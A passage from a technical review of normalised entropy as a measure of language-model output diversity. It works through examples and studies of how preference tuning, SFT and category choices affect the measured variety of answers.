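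The third choice of divisor is ln N, where N is the number of outputs. A score of 1 then means that every output fell into its own category. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* uses this version to detect questions on which a model is unsure. It suits that purpose because the questions have right answers, so ten samples with ten different meanings strongly suggest that the model is guessing. For open-ended questions, this version has the advantage of not needing a list of categories.

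Observed-category J is undefined when every output falls into one category, because H and ln 1 are both 0 and the score is 0/0. Fixed-list J and the ln N version both give 0 here, as long as K and N are at least 2. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) divides by the logarithm of the number of categories found and sets the score to 0 when there is only one. This convention is reasonable because, with two categories, J approaches 0 as one of them becomes rarer.

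Software that skips undefined values instead would leave out exactly the prompts on which the model has collapsed completely. In the experiment on Qwen3-14B-Instruct, all ten answers fell into one category for 28.5% of the questions at a temperature of 1.0, so the average would exclude more than a quarter of the test.

### A model that goes from ten answers to two

An invented example shows how far the three maxima can diverge. Before tuning, 100 answers to a prompt fall into ten categories with counts of 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Each category contributes −p ln p to the entropy, where p is its share:

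H = 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.285 + 0.230 + 0.202 + 0.169 + 0.150 + 0.105 + 0.078 + 0.046 = 1.948 nats

After tuning, the model gives only two of those answers, 50 times each. Each answer contributes 0.5 × ln 2 to H, so H is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-category J (S = 10, then 2) | 1.948 / 2.303 = 0.846 | 0.693 / 0.693 = 1 |
| Fixed-list J (K = 10) | 1.948 / 2.303 = 0.846 | 0.693 / 2.303 = 0.301 |
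| H / ln N (N = 100) | 1.948 / 4.605 = 0.423 | 0.693 / 4.605 = 0.151 |
| exp(H) | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Observed-category J has risen from 0.846 to 1, its highest possible value, even though eight of the ten answers have disappeared. The calculation is correct because the two remaining answers are equally frequent. J rose because the maximum entropy fell from ln 10 to ln 2, a larger proportional drop than that of the entropy itself. If more tuning removed one of the two remaining answers, J would drop to 0 or become undefined.

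Observed-category J can also fall when a model becomes more varied. Agrawal and Goyal found that putting a random word in front of the prompt made Google's Gemma 3 4B more diverse on requests such as "Name 10 Olympic sports". The average entropy per prompt rose from 3.85 to 4.16 bits, and the median number of different items rose from 18 to 35. Dividing each entropy by the logarithm of the matching count gives about 0.92 without the random word and 0.81 with it. These figures are rough because they combine an average with a median, but they suggest that J would have fallen even though both of the study's own measures rose.

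Fixed-list J correctly falls in the invented example, but its value depends on how many categories the list has. The tuned model's 50/50 split scores 0.631 with three categories, 0.301 with ten and 0.151 with a hundred, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell that the model behaved identically. Comparing models on the same list is safer. If the list grows from ten categories to a hundred and neither model uses the new ones, both scores halve, from 0.846 to 0.423 and from 0.301 to 0.151. The tuned model's score is still 36% of the other model's, because ln K cancels when one score is divided by the other.

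The ln N version has a similar weakness in that its scores depend on the number of outputs. An even split between two answers scores 0.301 with 10 outputs, 0.151 with 100 and 0.100 with 1,000, because the maximum entropy grows with the number of outputs while the entropy of the split stays the same. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* adopts this version to make entropy comparable across different numbers of samples, but it only puts the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1. Two models can be compared on that scale only if the analyst draws the same number of outputs from each. Even then, small samples tend to understate the entropy.

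### The maximum in recent papers

Researchers rarely use the three maxima unmodified. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests methods of steering, which means altering a model's internal activations to push its output towards a concept such as animals. It takes 30 outputs for each of five prompts. A second model extracts every animal mentioned and assigns it to one of six classes (mammals, reptiles, birds, amphibians, fish and insects) or to "other", which includes dragons. The categories are a fixed list of K classes plus one.

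The maximum entropy for K + 1 categories is log(K + 1), and the paper's formula divides by that, but its text gives the maximum as "log K + 1", which is wrong if read literally. For animals, where K = 6, the correct maximum is ln 7 = 1.95, whereas ln 6 + 1 is 2.79. Dividing by the larger figure would give a perfectly even spread a score of 0.70 instead of 1.

An "other" category is useful for catching unexpected answers, but counting it in the maximum rewards a model for giving them. To score 1 for animals, a model has to name creatures outside the six classes a seventh of the time. If it spreads its answers evenly over the six classes and never names anything else, it scores ln 6 / ln 7 = 0.92. For vehicles, which have only four classes, the same even spread scores 0.86.

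Appapogu and colleagues also compute a score for individual animals, such as dogs and lions. They divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of possible instances if that number is known and smaller than N, and by ln N otherwise, with N = 150. Because an output can mention several animals, the outputs could in principle contain more than 150 different ones, which could push the score above 1. They accept this because the outputs contain fewer than one instance on average. Both scores pool the five prompts, which suits a test of whether steering reaches the whole of a concept but would not show whether the model repeats itself on each prompt.

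A fixed list causes trouble when it is longer than the sample, because three answers cannot cover four categories. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, deal with this by dividing by the highest entropy that k answers can reach in m categories. The entropy is highest when the answers are spread as evenly as whole numbers allow. If q is k/m rounded down and r is the remainder k − mq, then r categories get q + 1 answers each and the other m − r get q, so

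H_max(k, m) = −r × ((q + 1)/k) × ln((q + 1)/k) − (m − r) × (q/k) × ln(q/k)

with 0 × ln 0 counted as 0. For five answers in four categories, the best split is 2, 1, 1, 1, and the maximum is 1.332 instead of ln 4 = 1.386. For three answers in four categories it is ln 3. An analyst who used ln 4 there could never get a score above 0.79.

The correction makes a score of 1 attainable, but three answers are still too few to be informative. Wang and her co-authors asked models about contested social norms, with two options that agree with a statement and two that disagree, and collected three answers for each statement. When they counted only agreement and disagreement, the three answers could either be unanimous, which scores 0, or split two to one, which is the most even split possible and scores 1. The average over all statements is therefore the share of statements on which the answers were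 not unanimous. For GPT-4o with three English wordings of the prompt, the average was 0.076, and increasing the temperature to 1.3 raised it to 0.128.

In a second task, the same researchers asked for 30 names of people in various professions and labelled each name by nationality, ethnicity and region. There are eight regions, so they used the formula above, which gives 2.07. They had no fixed list of nationalities or ethnicities, so they divided by ln 30, the entropy if all 30 names had different labels. Fifteen American and fifteen British singers would therefore score 0.20 for nationality and 0.33 for region, although the split is the same. The paper's main table averages the scores for all three attributes, so the size of that average is hard to interpret. The average can still be used to rank prompting methods, because every method has the same maxima.

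Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use normalised entropy to measure how much a model's answer depends on the wording of a question. They reword a question several times and use deterministic decoding, which always gives the same answer to the same wording. A model could therefore score 0 and still give varied answers when sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

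The researchers divide the entropy by ln N, where N is the number of paraphrases. They sort answers to factual questions into only three categories (correct, incorrect and not attempted), so with eight paraphrases the score cannot exceed ln 3 / ln 8 = 0.53, however much the model's answers vary. The number of paraphrases also varies, because the researchers discard any that change the question's meaning. On a set of school mathematics problems, a stricter filter lowered the average from 8.44 paraphrases per question to 4.37. An even split between two answers scores 0.50 with four paraphrases and 0.33 with eight, so the strictness of the filter alone can change the result.

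The score can also go above 1, because each set contains the original question as well as its paraphrases. If the original is counted, as it is in the paper's accuracy figures, eight paraphrases make nine wordings, and nine different answers to a mathematics problem give ln 9 / ln 8 = 1.06. With only one paraphrase, the denominator is ln 1 = 0, so the score is undefined. Faghih and colleagues also report the share of the most common answer and the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different answers, neither of which requires a maximum.

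## Why does preference tuning narrow outputs, and by how much?

RLHF and DPO have the same target distribution, which usually gives most of its probability to the few answers with the highest reward. It is harder to establish how much preference tuning narrows the outputs of real models, because SFT also reduces variety, sometimes by more than preference tuning does.

### The distribution that tuning aims for

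RLHF maximises a model's average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference copy. Write R(y) for the reward of answer y, p_ref(y) for its probability under the reference copy, and p(y) for its probability under the model in training. The quantity to maximise is

Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p_ref(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

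The best possible p multiplies each reference probability by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total before rescaling. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the quantity to maximise cancels p_ref and leaves

β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p*(y))

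The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between p and p*, so it is never negative and equals 0 only when p = p*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to describe such training as matching a target distribution.

DPO starts from the same formula, as Lambert explains in a lecture on RLHF. The expression for R(y) contains ln Z, which nobody can compute in practice, but Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the term cancels when DPO compares two answers. DPO can therefore fit the model directly to pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Lambert adds that the result holds only with the KL penalty, which some developers leave out when they train on checkable answers.

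Suppose the reference copy gives four answers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, their rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 0.1.

| Answer | Share before | Reward | exp(R/β) | Share × exp(R/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1.0 | 22,026 | 8,811 | 90.5% |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | 2,981 | 894 | 9.2% |
| C | 20% | 0.5 | 148 | 29.7 | 0.3% |
| D | 10% | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 0.008% |

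The entropy falls from 1.280 to 0.328 nats, fixed-list J from 0.92 to 0.24, and the effective number of answers from 3.6 to 1.4. An analyst who drew 100 answers from the tuned model would usually see only A and B. With counts of 91 and 9, observed-category J would be 0.44, nearly twice the fixed-list value, because its maximum entropy would be calculated from two categories instead of four.

The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. The next table keeps the same answers and rewards and changes only β.

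| β | Share of answer A | Fixed-list J | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.83 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.73 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.05 | 1.1 |

The formula depends on R and β only through their ratio, R/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

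### Why the penalty does not preserve variety

Since the penalty holds the model close to a more varied copy of itself, one might expect it to protect diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what the model would look like if training succeeded perfectly. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

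p*(a) / p*(b) = (p_ref(a) / p_ref(b)) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

A fixed difference in reward multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a fixed factor, which grows exponentially as β shrinks. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value of β. At that value, if two answers were equally likely before tuning, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

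Even a mild majority preference among annotators can have a large effect on a tuned model. Reward models usually treat the difference between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. If 60% of annotators prefer a to b, the odds are 1.5 and the difference is ln 1.5, or 0.41. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the ratio of a's probability to b's by 1.5. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a 60/40 split of opinion becomes a near-certainty. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Chakraborty and others that found that majority preferences were amplified in this way in RLHF with a single reward function.

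When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference copy, whatever the value of β. If one correct answer was 15 times as common as another before training, it remains 15 times as common. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is the normal case when a program checks the answers and gives every correct one a reward of 1. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to more common correct ones.

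Their experiment on this point produced more narrowing than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for both. Under ordinary training, across several values of β and several random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers in all but one run. In most runs that number was 1, which the model was more likely to output from the start. The optimum would have kept both numbers in their original ratio, so unless one was already very rare, the training process must have caused part of the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful adjustment.

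*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer with some probability in the reference copy keeps some probability after training, because exp(R/β) is never 0. But answer D in the example keeps a probability of only about 1 in 13,000, so it is unlikely to appear in a few hundred samples. The guarantee rules out a richness of 1 in the full distribution, but J can still be very close to 0.

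The formula also allows tuning to widen a distribution. If a model gives two good answers 70% and 30% of the time, and β is 0.1, an extra reward of 0.1 × ln(7/3) = 0.085 for the rarer one makes them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues built a training method on this idea, which raises the reward for good answers in proportion to how unlikely they are under the reference copy. In many runs of this method on the task of choosing 1 or 2, the model learned to give both about equally often.

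They also tested ordinary reinforcement learning on open-ended chat, using a reward model instead of a program that checks answers, and found only slight narrowing. The starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 4.01 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard algorithms, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while diversity of wording rose. Training toward a target that is narrow in theory therefore does not always narrow outputs much in practice.

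### Annotators and typical text

Whether tuning narrows a distribution depends on which answers earn the higher rewards. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour the response to which a base model assigns the higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. If annotators instead tended to prefer unusual answers, moderate tuning would make the shares more equal.

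Its effect on the optimum is simple to work out. Suppose that all answers are equally good, but annotators add a bonus of α ln p_ref(y) for familiarity. Then exp(R/β) equals p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, and the optimum is

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

This is the same operation as lowering the sampling temperature to 1/(1 + α/β), except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the weights. For example, annotators might see no difference in quality between four answers with initial shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. If α equals β, each probability is squared before rescaling, the shares become 53, 30, 13 and 3%, and J falls from 0.92 to 0.78. If β is a tenth of α, each probability is raised to the power of 11, the most common answer's share rises to 96%, and J falls to 0.13.

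More data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* notes that even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it, because it is a real feature of what annotators prefer. When responses are matched on correctness, the typical one may still be better in some other way, such as being easier to read. Some of this preference may therefore be justified, but the loss of variety is the same whether or not it is.

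### RLHF compared with SFT

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first careful comparisons of the stages. The team trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the SFT version on about 120,000 posts with summaries. For RLHF, they trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries, then tuned the SFT version with β = 0.05. Finally, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version at a temperature of 1.

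After RLHF, the model's summaries of the same post were much less diverse than the SFT model's on two of three measures. One was based on repeated word sequences and the other on the distance between the summaries' vector representations. The third measure, which used a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, showed no meaningful difference. Because the baseline had already undergone SFT, SFT cannot explain the losses.

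Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF reduced diversity across summaries of different posts, though by much less. Choosing the summary that the reward model scored highest from 16 SFT summaries did not reduce this diversity on the first two measures. This suggests that the tuning itself contributes to the loss, beyond any preference for high-reward summaries.

In initial experiments on a second task, following general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their measures were unsuitable, because other researchers designed them for outputs of about a sentence, whereas answers to instructions are longer and RLHF lengthens them further. The result is therefore weak evidence that diversity survived. On the summarisation task, they also tried a stronger KL penalty, expecting to recover some of the SFT version's diversity, but the diversity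 of summaries of the same post fell, and so did quality. The formula for the optimum predicts that a strong enough penalty brings the model back to its reference copy, so it is a poor guide to what happened in this training run.

### Losses at each stage of OLMo 3

SFT can itself remove much of a model's variety, as it did in the OLMo 3 checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, creative writing and contested questions of value. They drew 16 outputs per prompt, for about 500 prompts on most tasks, and measured diversity mainly by the distance between the outputs' vector representations.

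The checkpoints belong to three lineages. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

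| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Only the DPO column measures the effect of preference tuning. The difference between the base model and the finished Think model comes almost entirely from SFT. In the Instruct lineage, DPO accounted for 23 of the 66 points lost. Those 23 points were more than a third of the diversity left after SFT.

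Karouzos and colleagues connect the difference to the training data. The SFT data for Think consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct was trained on a broader mix of sources. This left DPO little variety to remove from Think. When a model's answers are all alike, the chosen and rejected answers in a pair are both close to what it would already generate, so training on them changes the model little.

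However, comparing the lineages does not isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model, so its figure of −38 is the net result of a 62% loss followed by a partial recovery. The preference data also differed, so DPO's larger effect on Instruct could come from the variety that remained, from the different preference pairs, or from both.

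Other studies disagree about how SFT affects diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that SFT can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of its training data, depending on the model and the dataset. These results are consistent if SFT mostly reproduces the diversity of its examples, which is low when two similar models wrote them all.

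The averages in the table also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct lineage, DPO cut diversity from 0.223 to 0.075 for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only from 0.276 to 0.225 for stories. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised diversity from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.078.

Variety of wording and variety of meaning often moved in opposite directions. For the Think model's stories, the measure of different word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished one, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, which is the effective number of different outputs after accounting for similarity, was about 3.4 for 16 outputs from the base model and 1.8 for 16 from the finished models.

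RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity even though it was trained without a KL penalty. The warning about weak penalties could still hold, because RL-Zero's rewards were checkable and equal for all correct answers. The RL-Zero models also changed less than the finished Think model. They answered 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

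Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out its reasoning makes a model's answers more alike. They had the Think models skip the reasoning and concluded that this did not recover diversity on any task, but their table shows that it did for summaries. Without the reasoning, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Quality fell sharply on the news summaries, so some of that variety may be of little use. Skipping the reasoning made little difference on mathematics, creative writing and questions of value, which supports their view that most of the narrowing is in the weights.

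### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

A model that stops making varied mistakes becomes less diverse but more useful. Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable outputs to separate this effect from the loss of variety among good answers. They measured diversity among all 16 outputs and among only the correct ones, then compared the two declines.

| Task | Share of the decline that remains among correct outputs |
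|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Completing Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the apparent collapse in diversity came from the removal of errors, while on IFEval most of it came from a narrower range of correct responses. A J score computed on all outputs would mix the two effects, because it counts wrong answers as categories too. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes measuring diversity only among outputs that are good enough to use. It found that preference-tuned models varied less in wording and sentence structure but, according to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, kept higher diversity among their high-quality outputs.

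The loss matters in practice even where the remaining answers are correct, because a common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and take the most frequent. On GSM8K this added 24 percentage points for the base model and 0.4 for the finished Think model, whose 16 answers were nearly always the same. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer lowered accuracy for every model, because that answer was often the misconception.

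### Repeated opinion questions

Most of these studies measure distances between texts. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) is closer to J because it counts answers on a fixed list. The paper is about "silicon sampling", in which researchers use a language model in place of survey respondents. The model receives details about a person, such as age, education and party, and answers a survey question as that person would.

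Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 20 five-option opinion questions as each of five personas, and repeated every combination 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The mean entropy was 0.145 nats. Dividing by the maximum, ln 5 = 1.609, gives a fixed-list J of 0.09. In 57 of the 100 combinations the model gave the same answer all 50 times, and in 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

Observed-category J would be undefined for those 57 combinations. If software skipped them, the average over the other 43 could be as high as 0.49, which is the value it would take if each had exactly two observed answers.

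The 9% was measured on one finished model, so it cannot show how much variety training removed. The right target is also not 100%, since people who share a persona's traits do not spread their opinions evenly over five options. For the population as a whole, Jang and colleagues had a better standard, which was how real respondents answered Pew Research Center surveys. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, or the proportion of answers that would have to change to make them match. Across 100 questions, the pooled answers of 100 personas had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results.

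When Jang and colleagues asked the model to state the percentages for the whole population in a single reply, the distance fell to 0.22, so the model had information about the population that its separate answers did not reflect. The gap was larger on artificial tasks whose prompts specified the distribution. When told to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. Across five such tasks, plain sampling had an average distance of 0.52 from the target, and the best of seven corrective prompts lowered it only to 0.43. Asking for the distribution itself, or for a list of examples that followed it, reduced the distance to 0.03.

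Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. On the 70/30 task, the model's log-probabilities for A and B differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Temperature divides that difference, and a 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(7/3) = 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Without the instruction to split the answers 70/30, the difference was 6.50, so the instruction made A even more likely relative to B.

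Changing the prompt worked better. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description from call to call, mean entropy rose by 0.417 nats. That would raise fixed-list J from 0.09 to about 0.35 with no change to the model. The distance from the Pew results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. But much of the added variety comes from differences between prompts, so a J computed this way is not comparable with one from a fixed prompt.

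### Before and after tuning

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five artificial tasks to find out what training contributed. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as SFT without RLHF, so preference tuning cannot be the whole cause.

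The base models' prompts included three worked examples, while the tuned models' prompts used a chat template and no examples, which could account for part of the gap. Jang and colleagues removed that difference in a second experiment by keeping the prompt the same throughout. They took the change in weights between a base model and its tuned version and added different proportions of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125%. Further pretraining on code did not raise the distance, which was 0.17 for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model built on the same base.

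They also followed OLMo 2, an earlier family than the one Karouzos and colleagues used, through its training stages. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. DPO added 0.090, slightly more than the 0.085 that SFT added, whereas in OLMo 3, SFT had the larger effect in both lineages. Because the studies used different tasks and measures, we can't tell from them which stage generally narrows outputs more. In both families, though, preference tuning accounts for less than half the total change.

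A larger distance from a target does not always mean lower evenness. If the target is 70/30, a model that answers 50/50 and one that answers 90/10 are both 0.20 away, and their J scores are 1 and 0.47. For a fair coin, though, the distance determines J exactly, because a distance of d means shares of 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d. The coin results of Jang and colleagues therefore convert into fixed-list J:

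| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | J, base | J, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The index clearly detects the narrowing on this task. But a coin toss is an easy case, because it has two categories, a known target and no ambiguity about which answers count as the same. The comparison also measures only the combined effect of all the tuning.

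None of the four main studies reports J for the same model immediately before and after preference tuning. Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues isolate the effect of preference tuning, but they measure word repetition and distances between texts. Jang and colleagues isolate it in OLMo 2 but report only distances from targets. GX-Chen and colleagues tracked the entropy of two valid answers during training, and dividing that entropy by ln 2 gives fixed-list J. However, their reward came from a program rather than from anyone's preferences. The SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are public, so this comparison would require only repeated sampling and a fixed list of answers.

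## How much does the score depend on the categories?

The same outputs can score below 0.5 or exactly 1, depending on how the analyst sorts them. Suppose a model makes ten trip suggestions, nine for beaches and one for a mountain. Sorting them by type of place gives two categories, with shares of 90% and 10%, and a J of 0.469. If all ten places are different, sorting by name gives ten equal categories and a J of 1.

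The choice of categories can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model suggests Bali four times, Crete once, Chamonix four times and Zermatt once. Its J is 1 by type of place and 0.86 by name, so it is more even than the first model by type but less even by name. Dividing by a different maximum would not remove the reversal, because the entropies also change order. The first model's entropy is 0.33 nats by type and 2.30 by name, while the second's is 0.69 by type and 1.19 by name.

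### Splitting a category

The chain rule for entropy describes what happens when an analyst divides coarse categories into finer ones:

H_fine = H_coarse + Σ P_g H_g

Here P_g is the share of coarse category g, and H_g is the entropy of the outputs within it. The share of a fine category is P_g multiplied by its share within g, so the logarithm of its share is the sum of the logarithms of these two factors. The surprise of "Bali" is therefore the surprise of getting a beach plus the surprise of getting Bali among the beaches. Averaging the surprise over all outputs gives the formula. For the first model, 0.325 + 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.303, which is ln 10.

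The added term is never negative, so splitting categories cannot lower H or exp(H). It can lower J, because the maximum rises too. Write W for the added term and m for the number of fine categories divided by the number of coarse ones. Then observed-category J becomes

J_fine = (H_coarse + W) / (ln S_coarse + ln m)

This is a weighted average of J_coarse and W / ln m, so J rises if W / ln m is greater than J_coarse and falls if it is smaller. For the first model, W / ln m is 1.98 / ln 5 = 1.23, far above the J_coarse of 0.469. The ratio can exceed 1 when the split is uneven, as it is here, where the beaches supplied nine of the ten names. For the second model, the ratio is 0.50 / ln 2 = 0.72, so J falls from 1.

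The chain rule also helps to locate a loss of diversity. If tuning changed the first model so that it named one beach nine times and the mountain once, J by type would stay at 0.469, while J by name would fall from 1 to 0.469. The coarse entropy would not change, so all the loss would be within the beaches, where the entropy would fall from ln 9 to 0.

### Exact match and fixed lists

The simplest way to make categories is exact match, which groups two outputs only if their text is identical, usually after converting it to lowercase and removing punctuation. This method gives the same categories every time and is hard to improve on for one-word answers. The main choice is how much to clean the text first, since "oak", "an oak" and "oak tree" may count as one answer or three.

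Exact match fails on longer answers because it counts every paraphrase as a new category. This matters less for some other purposes, such as detecting wrong answers by checking whether several answers agree. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), replacing exact match with a comparison of meaning made every agreement-based method slightly worse at detecting wrong answers on two sets of factual questions. That result does not justify using exact match to measure diversity, because a paraphrase should not count as variety.

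With a fixed list, a person or a model assigns each output to a listed category or to "other". The score depends on the length of the list and on what falls under "other". By the chain rule, merging a set of answers into "other" lowers the Shannon entropy by their combined share of outputs multiplied by the entropy within the set.

Merging all answers outside the list into one category can hide much of the effect of tuning. Suppose that 30 of a base model's 100 answers fall outside the list and all 30 are different. Merging them lowers the entropy by 0.3 × ln 30 = 1.02 nats. If only two of the tuned model's 100 answers fall outside the list, merging lowers its entropy by at most 0.02 × ln 2 = 0.01 nats. The measured entropy gap between the two models therefore shrinks by about one nat.

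### Clusters of meaning

Kuhn and colleagues introduced clustering by mutual entailment in 2023. Two answers match only if a classifier labels each as implying the other. The program usually takes the answers one at a time, adds each to a cluster it matches, and starts a new cluster for any answer that matches none.

Programs differ in which members of a cluster they compare with a new answer. The algorithm in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) compares it with only the first member. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures the variety of factual claims in model outputs, adds a claim to a cluster if it matches any member, then breaks up the larger clusters with a second algorithm. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting false answers to questions about images, puts all answers connected by a chain of matches in one cluster.

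These rules give different results when the classifier matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each cluster, the order A, B, C produces two clusters, {A, B} and {C}, and a J of 0.92. The order B, A, C produces one cluster, for which observed-category J is undefined. Joining chains of matches gives one cluster in any order, but a long chain can connect answers that have little in common.

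Mutual entailment also separates answers that differ only in detail. "A week in Bali with surfing lessons" implies "a week in Bali", but not the reverse, so they form two categories. Longer answers contain more details that can differ. Since RLHF tends to lengthen answers, a tuned model's answers could fall into more categories just because they are longer.

The main alternative uses embeddings, which are vector representations of the answers. *HEDGE* links two answers if their vectors' similarity reaches a threshold, and each connected group forms a cluster. A low enough threshold puts all answers in one cluster, while a high enough one puts each answer in its own cluster, so J is 1. *HEDGE* chooses the threshold that best separates true answers from false ones, but an analyst measuring diversity would need to base it on human judgements of which answers are the same.

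McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both approaches with sorting by a person. They used GPT-4-turbo to write questions with several correct short answers, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven, and kept 131 of them. They collected 100 answers to each from GPT-4o-mini.

The table covers the questions for which the person found more than one category. Normalised mutual information is 1 when two groupings are identical and 0 when one gives no information about the other. The last column gives the share of answer pairs for which the method and the person agreed on whether the two answers were the same. The radius is the greatest distance at which two vectors count as neighbours.

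| Method | Normalised mutual information | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 84% |
| Mutual entailment, judged by a small classifier | 0.64 | 85% |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.71 | 82% |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Embeddings, radius 0.10 | 0.57 | 79% |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.27 | 66% |

Embeddings do about as well as entailment at the best radius, but McCabe and colleagues needed human labels to find that radius. They also point out that similar answers need not be equivalent. For example, Corfu and Crete are different destinations but are likely to have similar vectors.

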